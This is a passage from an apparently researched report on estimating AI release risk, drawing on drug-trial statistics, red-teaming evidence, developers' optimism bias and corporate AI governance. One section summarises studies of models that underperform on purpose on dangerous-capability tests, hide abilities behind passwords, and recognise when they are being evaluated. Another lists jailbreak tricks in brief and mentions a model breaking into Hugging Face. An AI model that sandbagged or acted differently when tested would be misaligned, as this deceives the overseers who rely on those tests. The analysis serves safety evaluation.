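To update their opinion after a test, the developers multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an unsafe model would pass divided by the probability that a safe one would. AdvBench, a public set of test prompts, has 520 of them. If an unsafe model would fail one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one would fail one in 2,000, passing all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to about 44%. If the failure rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would lower it to about 7%.

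How far the odds that a model is unsafe must fall before release depends, like the break-even probability, on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's main example, releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before testing. The developer should then release only if the test gives a ratio of 0.01 or less.

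| Unsafe model's harm rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds 100-fold | Chance that an unsafe model passes all 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 | 95% |

Kaur examined eight public test suites. The largest has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to detect a harm rate of 1 in 100 but far too few to detect much lower rates. Kaur concludes that such tests are useful for common harms. For rare harms, the developer needs other evidence.

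The sample sizes depend on the assumptions. If an unsafe release cost 10,000 times as much as a delay, the developer would need about twice as many prompts. If an acceptable model were ten times as safe as an unsafe one, instead of twice as safe, about 5,100 clean prompts would be enough at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one request. If prompts come in families of 25 and the answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the largest suite's 2,100 prompts provide as much information as about 620 independent ones.

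A harm rate per prompt also does not give the probability of a disaster. That probability depends partly on whether someone who gets dangerous help from a model could then carry out an attack, which testing more prompts cannot show.

A developer could test for a more common event by scoring partial help as well as complete answers. Kaur considers more sensitive scoring the only way for an ordinary benchmark to detect a rare harm. But this works only if the more common event predicts the harm. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol as the company had hoped, but more patients died on it than without it.

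### Targeted tests

A skilled tester who adapts to the model's answers can learn much more than one who uses a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break the model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, about 0.11. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list, at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, would take about 4,400 prompts. Three failed campaigns would cut the odds that the model is unsafe 729-fold, well past the 100-fold target.

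A failed attack campaign is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable when the campaign breaks unacceptable models much more often than acceptable ones. If a campaign broke unacceptable models 90% of the time and acceptable models 85% of the time, five failures in a row would cut the odds that a model is unacceptable only about 7.6-fold, less than a single failure of a campaign that rarely broke acceptable models. Developers who report only how often an attack succeeds on unacceptable models leave out the other rate readers need to interpret a failure.

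Kaur invented these rates for illustration, and the real rates are hard to measure. To learn how often a campaign breaks unsafe models, a developer has to run it on a model it knows is dangerous. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report the result. Finding out how often the campaign breaks an acceptable model is even harder. Repeated campaigns must also be separate, with a different tester or a fresh start, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

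These figures support spending on a few expert campaigns to look for rare dangers, as long as the developer checks that the campaigns can find a danger when it is there. Tests can also show that a model has a rare danger much more easily than they can show that it doesn't. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, one harmful answer in 520 prompts provides about 26 times as much evidence, on Kaur's logarithmic scale, as a run with no harmful answers.

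### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a pill, which works the same way in a trial as it does at home, an AI model may behave differently if something in the conversation suggests a test. In a paper on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, van der Weij and colleagues showed that prompts could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while still doing well on tests of harmless ones. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password.

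In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to see whether they could tell which were which. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. Neither study found a model that had hidden a dangerous ability from its developer of its own accord, but together they show that a model can have both skills this would take.

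A model that recognises tests weakens the evidence from them more than a few wrong results would. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model can spot Kaur's better campaign by its style, and that it then behaves well every time. No number of campaigns that find nothing would cut the odds that the model is unsafe more than about fourfold, because a model that recognised one would recognise them all. A developer that started at even odds could never get the chance that the model is unsafe much below 20%, whereas three campaigns would bring it down to about 0.1% if the model couldn't recognise them. Kaur argues more generally that if one policy inside the model governs its behaviour in every test, more tests of any kind can't provide more information than that policy lets through.

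Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise as tests by building them from real conversations. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, mention two early projects of this kind, Anthropic's Clio and WildBench from the research institute AllenAI. Such tests should also better predict how models behave after release, though real conversations contain few attempts at the worst kinds of harm.

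Attackers also adapt, which a disease seldom does during the few years of a drug trial. Published attacks have bypassed safeguards by rewording a request in the past tense, translating it or putting it in a role-play. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, testers who make 1,000 attempts will probably see no successes. The first attacker to find the trick can then post it online, and it may work nearly every time for anyone who uses it. The harm rate that the developer measured before release can therefore be wrong within a week, even if it was correct at the time.

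### Staged release and monitoring

Drug regulators accept that trials will miss some harms, so they keep monitoring drugs after they go on sale. Moslemzadeh and colleagues note that about 4% of new drugs leave the market because of serious effects that the trials missed. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a central database. Weidinger and colleagues describe how such reports helped to link Covid-19 vaccines to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and led health authorities to change the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. They argue that AI developers need similar monitoring alongside their tests.

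By one estimate, voluntary reports miss over 90% of serious drug reactions, and they are poor at picking up an increase in something common, such as heart attacks. Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked whether British patient records could have done better with Vioxx. For 3,210 patients who had used the drug and had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they compared Vioxx use in the three months before the event with the same person's use in earlier periods. The link would have shown up two years after launch, about three years before Merck withdrew the drug. A more conventional comparison with other patients would have taken three years. However, the researchers already knew which drug and harm to look for, and someone screening thousands of combinations would have had to sort through many false alarms.

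A company that runs a model on its own servers has better information than drug regulators do, because it can record every request and look for misuse without waiting for a victim to complain. It can also withdraw the model from everyone at once. *Staged release*, in which a developer offers a model to a few users and gradually widens access, is therefore a natural counterpart to drug trials and the surveillance that follows them.

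The rule of three limits what a developer can conclude from each stage of a release. If vetted customers use a model a million times without serious harm, the harm rate could still be 3 in a million. Expanding use a hundredfold could then bring 300 harmful uses before the developer recognized the risk. In general, after a stage with no harmful events, the next stage could bring about three if it is the same size, or about 30 if it is ten times as large. Whether a developer can manage that many depends on how severe each one is, since an epidemic does far more damage than a wrong invoice.

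The vetted customers who get early access are the least likely to attempt an attack, so the developer learns little about what criminals would do from months of good behaviour by these customers. The first stage of release is better at revealing harms the model causes by itself, such as deleting files or breaking into systems during ordinary work.

Whether the limited first stage is worth its cost depends on how often warning signs would appear before a disaster. The $2 billion release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so its expected harm is $1 billion. A first stage that costs $300 million in lost sales is therefore worth the money if it would reveal at least 30% of such disasters in time to prevent them. That seems possible for cyberattacks, where criminals usually make many small attempts that a developer can see. It is much less likely for a biological attack,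 where one person might need a model's help only a few times and the first visible sign might be people falling ill.

Developers also can't finish studying one model before the next goes on sale. Even in the best reconstruction, the harm from Vioxx became detectable only after two years on the market, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about three months. Results from one model apply to the next only if the two behave alike.

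None of these methods works after a developer publishes a model's weights. Merck could stop most of the harm from Vioxx by stopping sales, because patients needed new pills every month. People who have downloaded a model can keep it, and the developer can't see how they use it. A developer can first run the model on its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if nothing goes wrong. But that trial tests the model with filters and monitoring, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them.

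## Whether companies' estimates are biased toward going ahead

Tests leave much to judgement, often by people who work on the project. A company with many projects could tolerate errors that were too optimistic as often as too pessimistic. A consistent bias towards going ahead is more dangerous because it pushes every close decision the same way. The hypothetical drug described earlier is worth taking into phase II only if its chance of passing is above about 9%. If the team estimates 12% when the true chance is 8%, an expected loss of $9 million looks like an expected gain of $17 million.

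### Forecasts checked against results

The most direct way to check for bias is to record forecasts and later compare them with what happened. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) did this in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. They emailed the lead scientists of 4,443 newly registered trials between 2013 and 2017, and 740 replied. They asked each scientist how likely it was that the main result would be statistically significant in the new treatment's favour, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish on schedule.

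The table shows the *Brier score* of each set of forecasts, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with an event counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The last column shows the score for using the success rate of earlier or similar trials as the forecast.

| Event | Trials | Average forecast | Actual rate | Investigators' score | Score using the general rate |
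|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result favours the treatment | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recruits the planned number | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finishes on schedule | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators' forecasts understated the chance of a disappointing main result by a factor of 1.4, of a recruitment shortfall by a factor of 2.7 and of a late finish by a factor of 3.1. They did have some insight into their own trials. If one trial succeeded on its main result and another didn't, their forecasts would have ranked the successful one higher about 76% of the time.

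Only one investigator in six replied, and 81 of the 104 trials with a main result had no commercial sponsor, so the study is a poor measure of drug companies' errors. It does suggest that people can be too optimistic about their own work even without commercial incentives.

Evidence on sales forecasts looks different. Cha, Rifai and Sarrah compared more than 1,700 analysts' forecasts with the actual peak revenue of 260 drugs launched between 2002 and 2011. Business Insider reported that more than 60% of the forecasts were wrong by over 40%. According to Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts*, forecasts were off by 71% a year before launch and improved by only a few percentage points at a time over several years of actual sales.

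The median forecast was within 4% of the truth, so the errors were large but showed little bias in either direction. Some coverage took them as proof of optimism because many forecasts overshot by more than 160%. Later figures are also ambiguous. L.E.K. Consulting's *Launch Monitor Lessons Learned* found that 40% of products sold over 20% less than analysts had forecast just before launch, while about half met or beat the forecasts. Deloitte's *Successful drug launch strategy* found that 36% of new drugs approved in the United States between 2012 and 2017 missed market expectations in their first year. All these forecasts came from outside analysts, who have less reason than a project team to want a particular drug to continue.

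### Why projects keep going

Money and time already spent on a project shouldn't affect whether a company continues it, since the company can't get them back. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) tested whether these past investments do affect the decision, using 11,228 projects that had completed a phase I or phase II trial and met its goals. Each project was one drug for one disease. On average, trials finished nearly a year later than the expected end dates that companies must report to a public registry.

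Companies dropped 31% of the projects after the trial. A delay one standard deviation longer lowered that share by 4.4 percentage points, or about a seventh. Delay leaves a drug with less patent protection, so it should, if anything, have made stopping more attractive.

A delay might still have a good cause, such as a team learning something useful. Guenzel and Liu therefore looked at delays caused by crowding, which occurs when other companies' trials fill a hospital and slow recruitment regardless of the drug's quality. A one-standard-deviation rise in crowding delayed a trial by almost four months, and these delays reduced terminations about as much as delays in general did. Crowding had no clear link to the drug's estimated chance of approval or to the quality of the hospitals. The result also held when Guenzel and Liu counted only crowding from trials for unrelated diseases.

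Cost had a similar effect. When foreign currencies rose against the dollar, American companies' overseas trials became more expensive than planned, and the companies became slightly less likely to drop those drugs. A one-standard-deviation rise in cost lowered terminations by 1.75 points.

The person who made the original decision seems to be part of the explanation. The effect of delay was about twice as large when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial, though the difference was only borderline significant. The effect was also larger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. Investors may read a cancelled project as bad news about the company or its leader.

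Guenzel and Liu call this "excess" commitment, though some of the extra persistence did good. A six-month delay from crowding raised a rare-disease drug's chance of eventually reaching the market by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of just over 10%. But a one-year delay also led companies to start about one fewer new project in the following year, compared with a median of four.

Each extra month of delay was associated with about 1% more reports of side effects after launch, which would be about 12% for a year, but the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The regulator had also approved every drug in the safety analysis, so any drug a company should have dropped had already passed an outside check. The study is weak evidence that patients are harmed when companies hold on to projects for bad reasons, though it is good evidence that companies do so.

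### Pay for progress

Companies can also pay their managers for advancing projects. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, read the annual reports of 42 large drug companies and recorded whether executives' bonuses or share awards depended on research goals, such as the number of drugs that advanced to the next phase. The share of companies with such schemes rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. Among companies that disclosed the weight of these goals, the average was about a quarter of variable pay.

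The researchers then followed 3,802 projects from 2006 to 2020. They compared drugs that companies had invented themselves with drugs licensed from others, reasoning that managers examine licensed drugs more sceptically because they cost more. At companies without progress-linked pay, the in-house drugs did at least as well in phase II as the licensed ones. At companies with such pay, the in-house drugs' success rate fell by 12 to 25 percentage points relative to the licensed drugs, depending on the controls used. Only about 30% of all drugs passed phase II, so this is a large effect.

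The gap showed no clear trend before companies adopted the schemes and opened up afterwards, which is evidence against companies having adopted them because their projects were failing. Companies also had about two more in-house projects nine years after adoption, compared with a median of six. This fits the explanation that managers let weaker drugs through. But companies chose whether to adopt the schemes, so some other change at the same time could explain part of the result. This makes the evidence weaker than the evidence on delays, where crowding was closer to a random experiment.

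Phase II may be the phase most vulnerable to bias because the team knows much more than its superiors about whether an untested drug is likely to work. Before phase I, companies collect fairly standard safety data, and before phase III they have patient results and must justify a large expense. In phases I and III, the effect of progress-linked pay was mixed or even favourable. A higher pass rate in phase I is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers counted a drug as successful if the company moved it on, and managers with a bonus at stake may have stopped fewer drugs.

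Consultants and scientists from Boston Consulting Group and Bristol Myers Squibb named this behaviour *progression-seeking* in 2016. They considered it rational for employees who gain raises, job security and prestige when a project advances. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) point out in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* that the penalty for being wrong is small, since colleagues may praise a team for persevering with a drug that fails. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." In a review of its own failures, AstraZeneca also suspected that targets for the number of projects had pushed weak drugs forward.

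Stage gates don't necessarily prevent this. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of the former phone maker Sony Ericsson, describes three ways projects got past them. Early on, nobody knew enough to disprove a project's business case. Later, staff could have disproved it, but they were concentrating on finishing and stopped updating it. When someone did revise a case downwards, the extra attention from managers seemed to make cancellation less likely. The researchers found the same pattern at a second company.

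The main evidence against such a bias is that drug companies cancel many projects. Epistemic AI (2026), which sells analysis to the industry, examined 3,180 trials that companies ended early between 2013 and 2023 and found that business reasons and portfolio changes were the most common triggers in phases II and III. According to Chancellor's figures in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), 38% of disclosed failures came in phase I and under 1% at the approval stage, which suggests that companies are dropping weak drugs before the expensive trials. Da Rin and colleagues also found that companies dropped their own drugs for strategic reasons more often than licensed ones.

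These figures show that companies can stop projects, but not whether they stop enough of them. A company that cancels 60% of its drugs is still biased if it should have cancelled 70%, and detecting that requires a comparison like the one Guenzel and Liu made.

### What managers say about themselves

Surveys suggest which biases managers notice. Bieske and colleagues asked 92 people at drug and biotechnology companies in 2023 about decisions they had taken part in. Alacrita's *The hidden pitfalls of unconscious bias in drug development* gives the five biases they saw most often:

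- **Confirmation bias:** people discount evidence against a view they already hold.
- **Champion bias:** a project gets credit for its advocate's past successes.
- **Misaligned incentives:** what pays the individual differs from what is good for the company.
- **Consensus bias:** leaders overestimate how far others share their preferences.
- **Groupthink:** the group values agreement so highly that it makes irrational decisions.

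Respondents also mentioned fear of challenging authority and of being punished for failure, which would keep doubts out of a written estimate. Truebel and Seidler surveyed senior decision makers in 2022 and concluded that top leadership is responsible for reducing bias, according to Strategic Decisions Group's *Mitigating Biases in Pharmaceutical R&D Decision-Making*. Seidler works for that firm, which advises companies on decisions.

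Surveys can't show how much money a bias cost or whether it changed a decision. People are also bad at recognizing their own biases. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *Debiasing decision making in marketing management* reports that managers identify significantly more biases in others than in themselves. The surveys are useful mainly because people inside the industry describe the same pressures that the two larger studies inferred from project records.

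### The optimizer's curse

A company can overestimate the value of the projects it chooses even if nobody is biased toward going ahead. Suppose it estimates the value of ten projects that are all worth the same, with errors that follow a bell curve centered on zero and have a standard deviation of $100 million. If it picks the project with the highest estimate, that project's error is probably large and positive. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the chosen project will look about $154 million better than it is, on average. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

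| Projects compared | How much the chosen one is overestimated |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 2 | $56 million |
| 5 | $116 million |
| 10 | $154 million |
| 20 | $187 million |
| 100 | $251 million |

Real projects differ in value, so choosing among them is worthwhile, but the curse remains. If the true values of the ten projects also have a standard deviation of $100 million, the project with the highest estimate will look about $218 million better than the average project. Half of that difference is real and half is error. A company that knew both standard deviations could correct for this by moving every estimate halfway towards the average. The wide scatter in sales forecasts therefore matters even though the median forecast was about right.

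The same thing happens in reverse when a company looks for the smallest risk. Suppose an AI developer compares ten release plans with different safeguards and rules about who gets access. Every plan has a true expected harm of $400 million, and every estimate has a standard deviation of $100 million. The lowest estimate will be about $246 million on average, and the developer will choose that plan believing it is safer than the others.

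Estimates of the chance of a rare disaster are more likely to be wrong by a factor than by a fixed amount. Suppose a developer is choosing among ten plans, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a typical estimate is three times too high or too low. The lowest of the ten estimates will usually be around 1 in 5,400. If the developer's limit is 1 in 10,000, every plan carries ten times the permitted risk, but a single plan would still pass about 2% of the time, and at least one of the ten would pass about 17% of the time.

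These figures assume the errors are independent. Plans for releasing one model will share testers, methods and blind spots, so choosing among them inflates the estimate less. If half the variance in the errors were common to all the plans, the gap of $154 million would shrink to $109 million. But the common error would remain, and comparing the plans would not reveal it.

Competition can have the same effect across companies. If ten developers independently estimate the danger of releasing similar models and each acts on its own estimate, the one that underestimates the danger most is likely to release first. The risk to the public then depends on the most optimistic developer's estimate, even if the average estimate is accurate.

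### What carries over to AI developers

The optimizer's curse follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any company that chooses among options by comparing uncertain estimates. The other evidence comes from studies of drug companies, trial investigators and phone makers. None of these studies measured how AI developers reward staff for launches or compared developers' risk forecasts with later events, so they can't show whether those forecasts are biased toward release, or by how much.

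Individual incidents are weak evidence of bias. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and the error made its work easier, which is consistent with a bias towards going ahead. But a developer that overestimates a danger usually has no incident to report, so most public failures would involve underestimates even if estimates were right on average.

There are reasons to expect a similar pattern at AI companies. Da Rin and colleagues found the damage from progress-linked pay where a project team knew much more than its supervisors. The staff who test a frontier model also know more about its weaknesses than the board does, and tests for the worst harms are far from standardized. Guenzel and Liu found the strongest attachment to delayed projects where the leader had not changed, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it was founded. Their result also suggests a possible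 problem with safety pauses. A pause gives a developer time to reduce the danger, but the added time and expense could make the company more reluctant to abandon the model if the safety work fails.

Even a manager who ignores past spending would face pressure to release a finished model, because, as with a drug close to approval, most of the cost has already been paid and little spending remains. The expected harm to other people could still change the decision, but the manager's estimate of that harm is the figure most open to wishful thinking.

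AI teams also get worse feedback than drug teams. An over-optimistic drug team usually learns of its mistake when the trial fails, and the company bears the loss. An over-optimistic AI team may take each release without a disaster as confirmation, even though a run of safe releases is weak evidence about rare disasters.

Bias matters more when the decision is close. The $2 billion release that might cause a $1 trillion disaster breaks even if the chance of disaster is 1 in 500. If its developer's estimates were three times too low, roughly the investigators' error about finishing on time, any estimate between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 500 would lead to the wrong decision. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would have to be 20 times too low to lead to the wrong decision. But the factor of three comes from forecasts of common events, and errors about rare events could be larger.

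### Which remedies work

Starting from past success rates has the best direct support. Benjamin and colleagues found that the general rate predicted recruitment and timing much better than the investigators did, and predicted the main result about as well. The investigators could still tell promising trials from weak ones, which a single rate can't do, so a sensible method is to start from the rate and adjust it by a limited amount using the team's knowledge. That is difficult for AI disasters, which have no past rate, but a developer could check its staff's predictions of more frequent events, such as how long outside testers need to defeat a new safeguard or how many security incidents follow a launch. If staff were regularly too optimistic about those, the developer would have grounds to distrust their view of the rarer harms.

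Using outside reviewers is a popular proposal, but it has less evidence behind it. Alacrita recommends periodic checks by people with no stake in the project, a service that it sells. A company examines a drug as an outsider before licensing it, and in the data of Da Rin and colleagues, 13.6% of licensed drugs reached approval, compared with 5.3% of in-house drugs. But some of that gap arises because companies pick better drugs to license, and some because licensing contracts make it harder to cancel a drug for business reasons. Delay also has a weaker effect after a change of chief executive, which suggests that a new decision maker helps, though companies don't replace their leaders at random. Neither comparison directly tests an outside panel.

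Da Rin and colleagues' results are a good reason to stop paying people for moving projects forward. It is less certain that paying them to abandon projects works. Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that firms that drop projects during development tend to release money in steps, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward efficient abandonment. This is an association, and firms already willing to drop projects may be more likely to adopt such rewards. A bonus for stopping could also lead managers to abandon good drugs. A more modest step for an AI developer would be to ensure that nobody who signs off a risk estimate earns a bonus when the model launches.

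Companies can also set the conditions for stopping before the results arrive. This should help prevent what happened at Sony Ericsson, where staff stopped revisiting the business case once they were focused on finishing. But Alacrita describes drug teams that loosen their criteria as the evidence gets worse, for instance by accepting two doses a day when the plan required one. Criteria offer limited protection if the project's own leaders can change them, and OpenAI rewrote its rules in the same month that a model may have reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. Criteria probably work better when someone other than the project's leaders has to approve changes, as with a drug trial's monitoring board, but none of these studies measured the difference.

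A developer can correct for the optimizer's curse by retesting the plan that looked safest, with new testers and new prompts, and using only the second result as its estimate of the risk. In the example with ten plans, the second estimate would average $400 million, the true figure, instead of $246 million. The developer has to accept the second result, because retesting until a plan passes reintroduces the bias. The second test also can't correct a mistake that both tests share, such as failing to try the same route to disaster.

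## How companies that use AI weigh its risks

Companies that use AI face a smaller version of the developer's decision whenever someone proposes a new tool. Drug companies should be well prepared for it, since they already estimate probabilities of success and stop projects at stage gates. They have begun to apply those methods to AI, but mainly to estimate a tool's value, and they assess its possible errors in a separate process.

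### AI as a higher chance of success

*Is AI Pharma's 'Fool's Gold'?* (Sidders, 2026) proposes a way to put a money value on AI in early research. Sidders is chief scientific officer of Biorelate, which sells AI software for searching the biomedical literature. He uses the probability of technical success (PTS), the chance that a biological target (the molecule a drug would act on) gets through early research and is ready for human trials. A team usually starts at 10% to 30% and adjusts for evidence. A convincing account of how the drug would work might add 10 points, and a known safety risk might subtract 10. If an AI tool finds new evidence, the team scores the target again and counts the change in PTS as the tool's contribution.

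Sidders then converts percentage points into dollars. For a drug with peak sales of $275 million a year, a rise of 10 points is worth 0.10 × $275 million = $27.5 million. If the tool does the same for five projects out of ten, the total gain is $137.5 million. He describes both figures as gains in expected net present value.

The multiplication is correct, but the result is not a net present value. Peak sales are one year's revenue, before any costs, and PTS only measures the chance of reaching human trials. In Chancellor's figures, 6.7% of the programmes that enter phase I win approval. Suppose that the drug's profits would be worth three times its peak sales at launch, or $825 million, and that launch is 13.5 years away. At a 10% discount rate, the extra 10 points are worth

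0.10 × 0.067 × $825 million / 1.1¹³·⁵ = about $1.5 million

That is about an eighteenth of the published figure, and the company would still have to pay for the trials.

The portfolio figure is also doubtful because five scores rise and none fall, although Sidders says that a lower score can help a company drop a bad target. Evidence that a tool finds in old papers changes only the company's estimate of a drug. If the earlier estimates were fair, new evidence should lower them about as much as it raises them. So either the company had been too pessimistic or the tool is biased towards favourable evidence. If five scores rose to 40% and five fell to 20%, the average would stay at 30%, and the company would gain by moving money to the stronger five.

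The calculation has no term for harm, so a safety risk counts only because it makes the drug less likely to advance. If the tool misread a paper and reported an effect that didn't exist, the score would rise and the company would record a $27.5 million gain.

### AI as saved time

AI can also be worth money because it shortens clinical trials. Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026), who work for Unlearn.AI, describe the company's method in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*. A *digital twin* is a model's prediction of how a particular patient would have fared on the usual treatment. A company that compares patients with their twins can give everyone in the trial the new drug, without a comparison group, so it needs fewer patients and can finish sooner.

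A company can easily weigh this using risk-adjusted net present value. For the hypothetical drug described earlier, launching six months sooner would raise the value before phase II from $133 million to $145 million. The gain would disappear if the tool cut the chance of phase III success from 60% to about 57%. That could happen, because nobody assigns patients to the two groups at random. If the trial's patients differ from past patients in ways the data don't record, the twins can make a weak drug look good. The company's calculation would include the cost of a failed phase III trial, but not the harm to patients who took a useless drug in the meantime.

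### What the FDA asks for

Companies that use AI to produce evidence for the FDA have to consider errors more directly. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that they take seven steps: define the question, specify the model's role in answering it, rate the risk, plan tests, run them, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

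FDA's risk rating combines *model influence*, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how bad a wrong answer would be.

| Use of AI | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
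| A model checks how full every vial is, and staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |

As the risk rises, FDA expects stricter performance criteria, closer oversight and fuller documentation. It may ask for very little about a low-risk model, but for details of a high-risk model's design, training data and testing. As in the vial example, a company can also lower a model's risk rating by checking its work, without changing the model.

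The first model would be high-risk however much money it saved, and FDA doesn't ask companies to weigh the savings against the harm from missed reactions. Suppose the model sends 300 participants home and saves $2,000 on each, or $600,000 in total. If a reaction at home has a 1 in 5 chance of being fatal, and the company values a life at $10 million, each missed reaction has an expected cost of $2 million. The model is then worth using only if it misses a reaction in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it sends home. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 3,000 such people without a reaction, ten times as many as the trial would send home.

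FDA's recommendations exclude drug discovery, the use that Sidders values. They also exclude cybersecurity risks and office uses that don't affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of studies. They do cover digital twins when a company submits the results as evidence.

The January 2025 document is still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists it alongside ten principles the agency issued with the European Medicines Agency in January 2026. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the principles also call for a risk-based approach throughout a product's life. The commissioner who championed AI at the agency and its chief AI officer have both left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports uncertainty about how fast the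 agency's AI plans will advance.

### A risk score for AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out several steps by itself, so a sensible final answer can hide a mistake along the way. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, offer a method for deciding how much testing an agent needs before a drug company uses it in clinical development. Most of them work for AstraZeneca, the chip company NVIDIA, or IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. Their formula is

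risk score = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Autonomy is scored from 1, for an agent that looks up text, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules. The reversibility and transparency multipliers are 1, 1.25 or 1.5, with higher values for actions that are harder to undo or check. The patient impact multiplier uses the same values but can also be 3, for direct care or safety-critical actions. Scores below 5 are low risk, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 high, 20 to 35 very high, and above 35 critical.

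| Use | Calculation | Score | Tier | Tier with narrower multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing who has a disease and how doctors treat it | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 | 10.0 | High | Moderate |
| Choosing trial sites | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 | 6.9 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Forecasting recruitment and suggesting remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 | 11.7 | High | Moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 30.4 | Very high | High |

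The first two are real AstraZeneca agents, and the other two are illustrations. For the site-selection agent, the company compares its rankings with past decisions, has experts review them and tests how well they hold up when data are missing. For the trial-design agent, the company also requires independent clinical and statistical reviews and a log of every step, and it does not let the agent change the trial plan by itself.

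Patient safety can override the score. An agent that only makes recommendations about direct patient care might score 5 × 3 = 15, which would be high risk, but the rules put it in the very high tier. An agent that takes such actions itself is always rated critical. This works like GSK's tenfold safety margin, because no other feature of the agent can offset the danger to patients.

The scores are less solid. Burugupalli and colleagues chose the multipliers to spread the scores out and did not base them on failure data. With narrower multipliers, three of the four uses drop a tier, so a team that wanted an easier approval could argue for narrower ones. A company should therefore fix the multipliers before anyone rates an agent. The patient-impact multiplier also stops at 3, so it is the same whether an error could injure one person or thousands. The group plans to test the method for 12 to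 18 months, partly to see whether independent raters put the same agent in the same tier.

Burugupalli and colleagues want companies to rate an agent by what it could reach if its controls failed, instead of by what it has permission to do, which would help them account for severe harm. They cite the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face as a reason to test such controls before trusting them.

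### How many companies check first

In 2026, 64% of organisations assessed the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity*. Of all the organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% checked only once. But security checks cover only ways to attack a tool or steal data through it, so a lending model could pass one and still wrongly reject applicants.

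Estimates of how many companies manage AI risk vary with the question asked. A PwC survey of chief executives found that 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk, while the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many have a procedure in place, since an organisation can be working on governance without having one.

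In research by G2, a software marketplace, half of the respondents described AI approval as led by a committee or moderately centralised, and senior leaders generally had the final word on riskier uses. Boards seem more interested in AI spending than in controls. Grant Thornton, which sells advice on AI governance, surveyed 950 senior leaders for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports the survey's findings that three-quarters of boards had approved major AI investments and 48% had set no expectations for AI governance. If both figures describe the same boards, at least 23% had approved major investments without setting expectations. Of the leaders surveyed, 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days.

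In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, the average organisation scrapped 46% of its AI pilots before putting them into production, and respondents named cost, data privacy and security among the main obstacles. The ABA Journal's *Company execs who don’t deliver on AI may face job risks* describes a survey in which 85% of chief information officers said that trouble explaining AI results had delayed or stopped projects. That figure doesn't separate delays from cancellations, and neither survey measures how many projects companies dropped because of a possible severe harm.

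### A loss the business case had not allowed for

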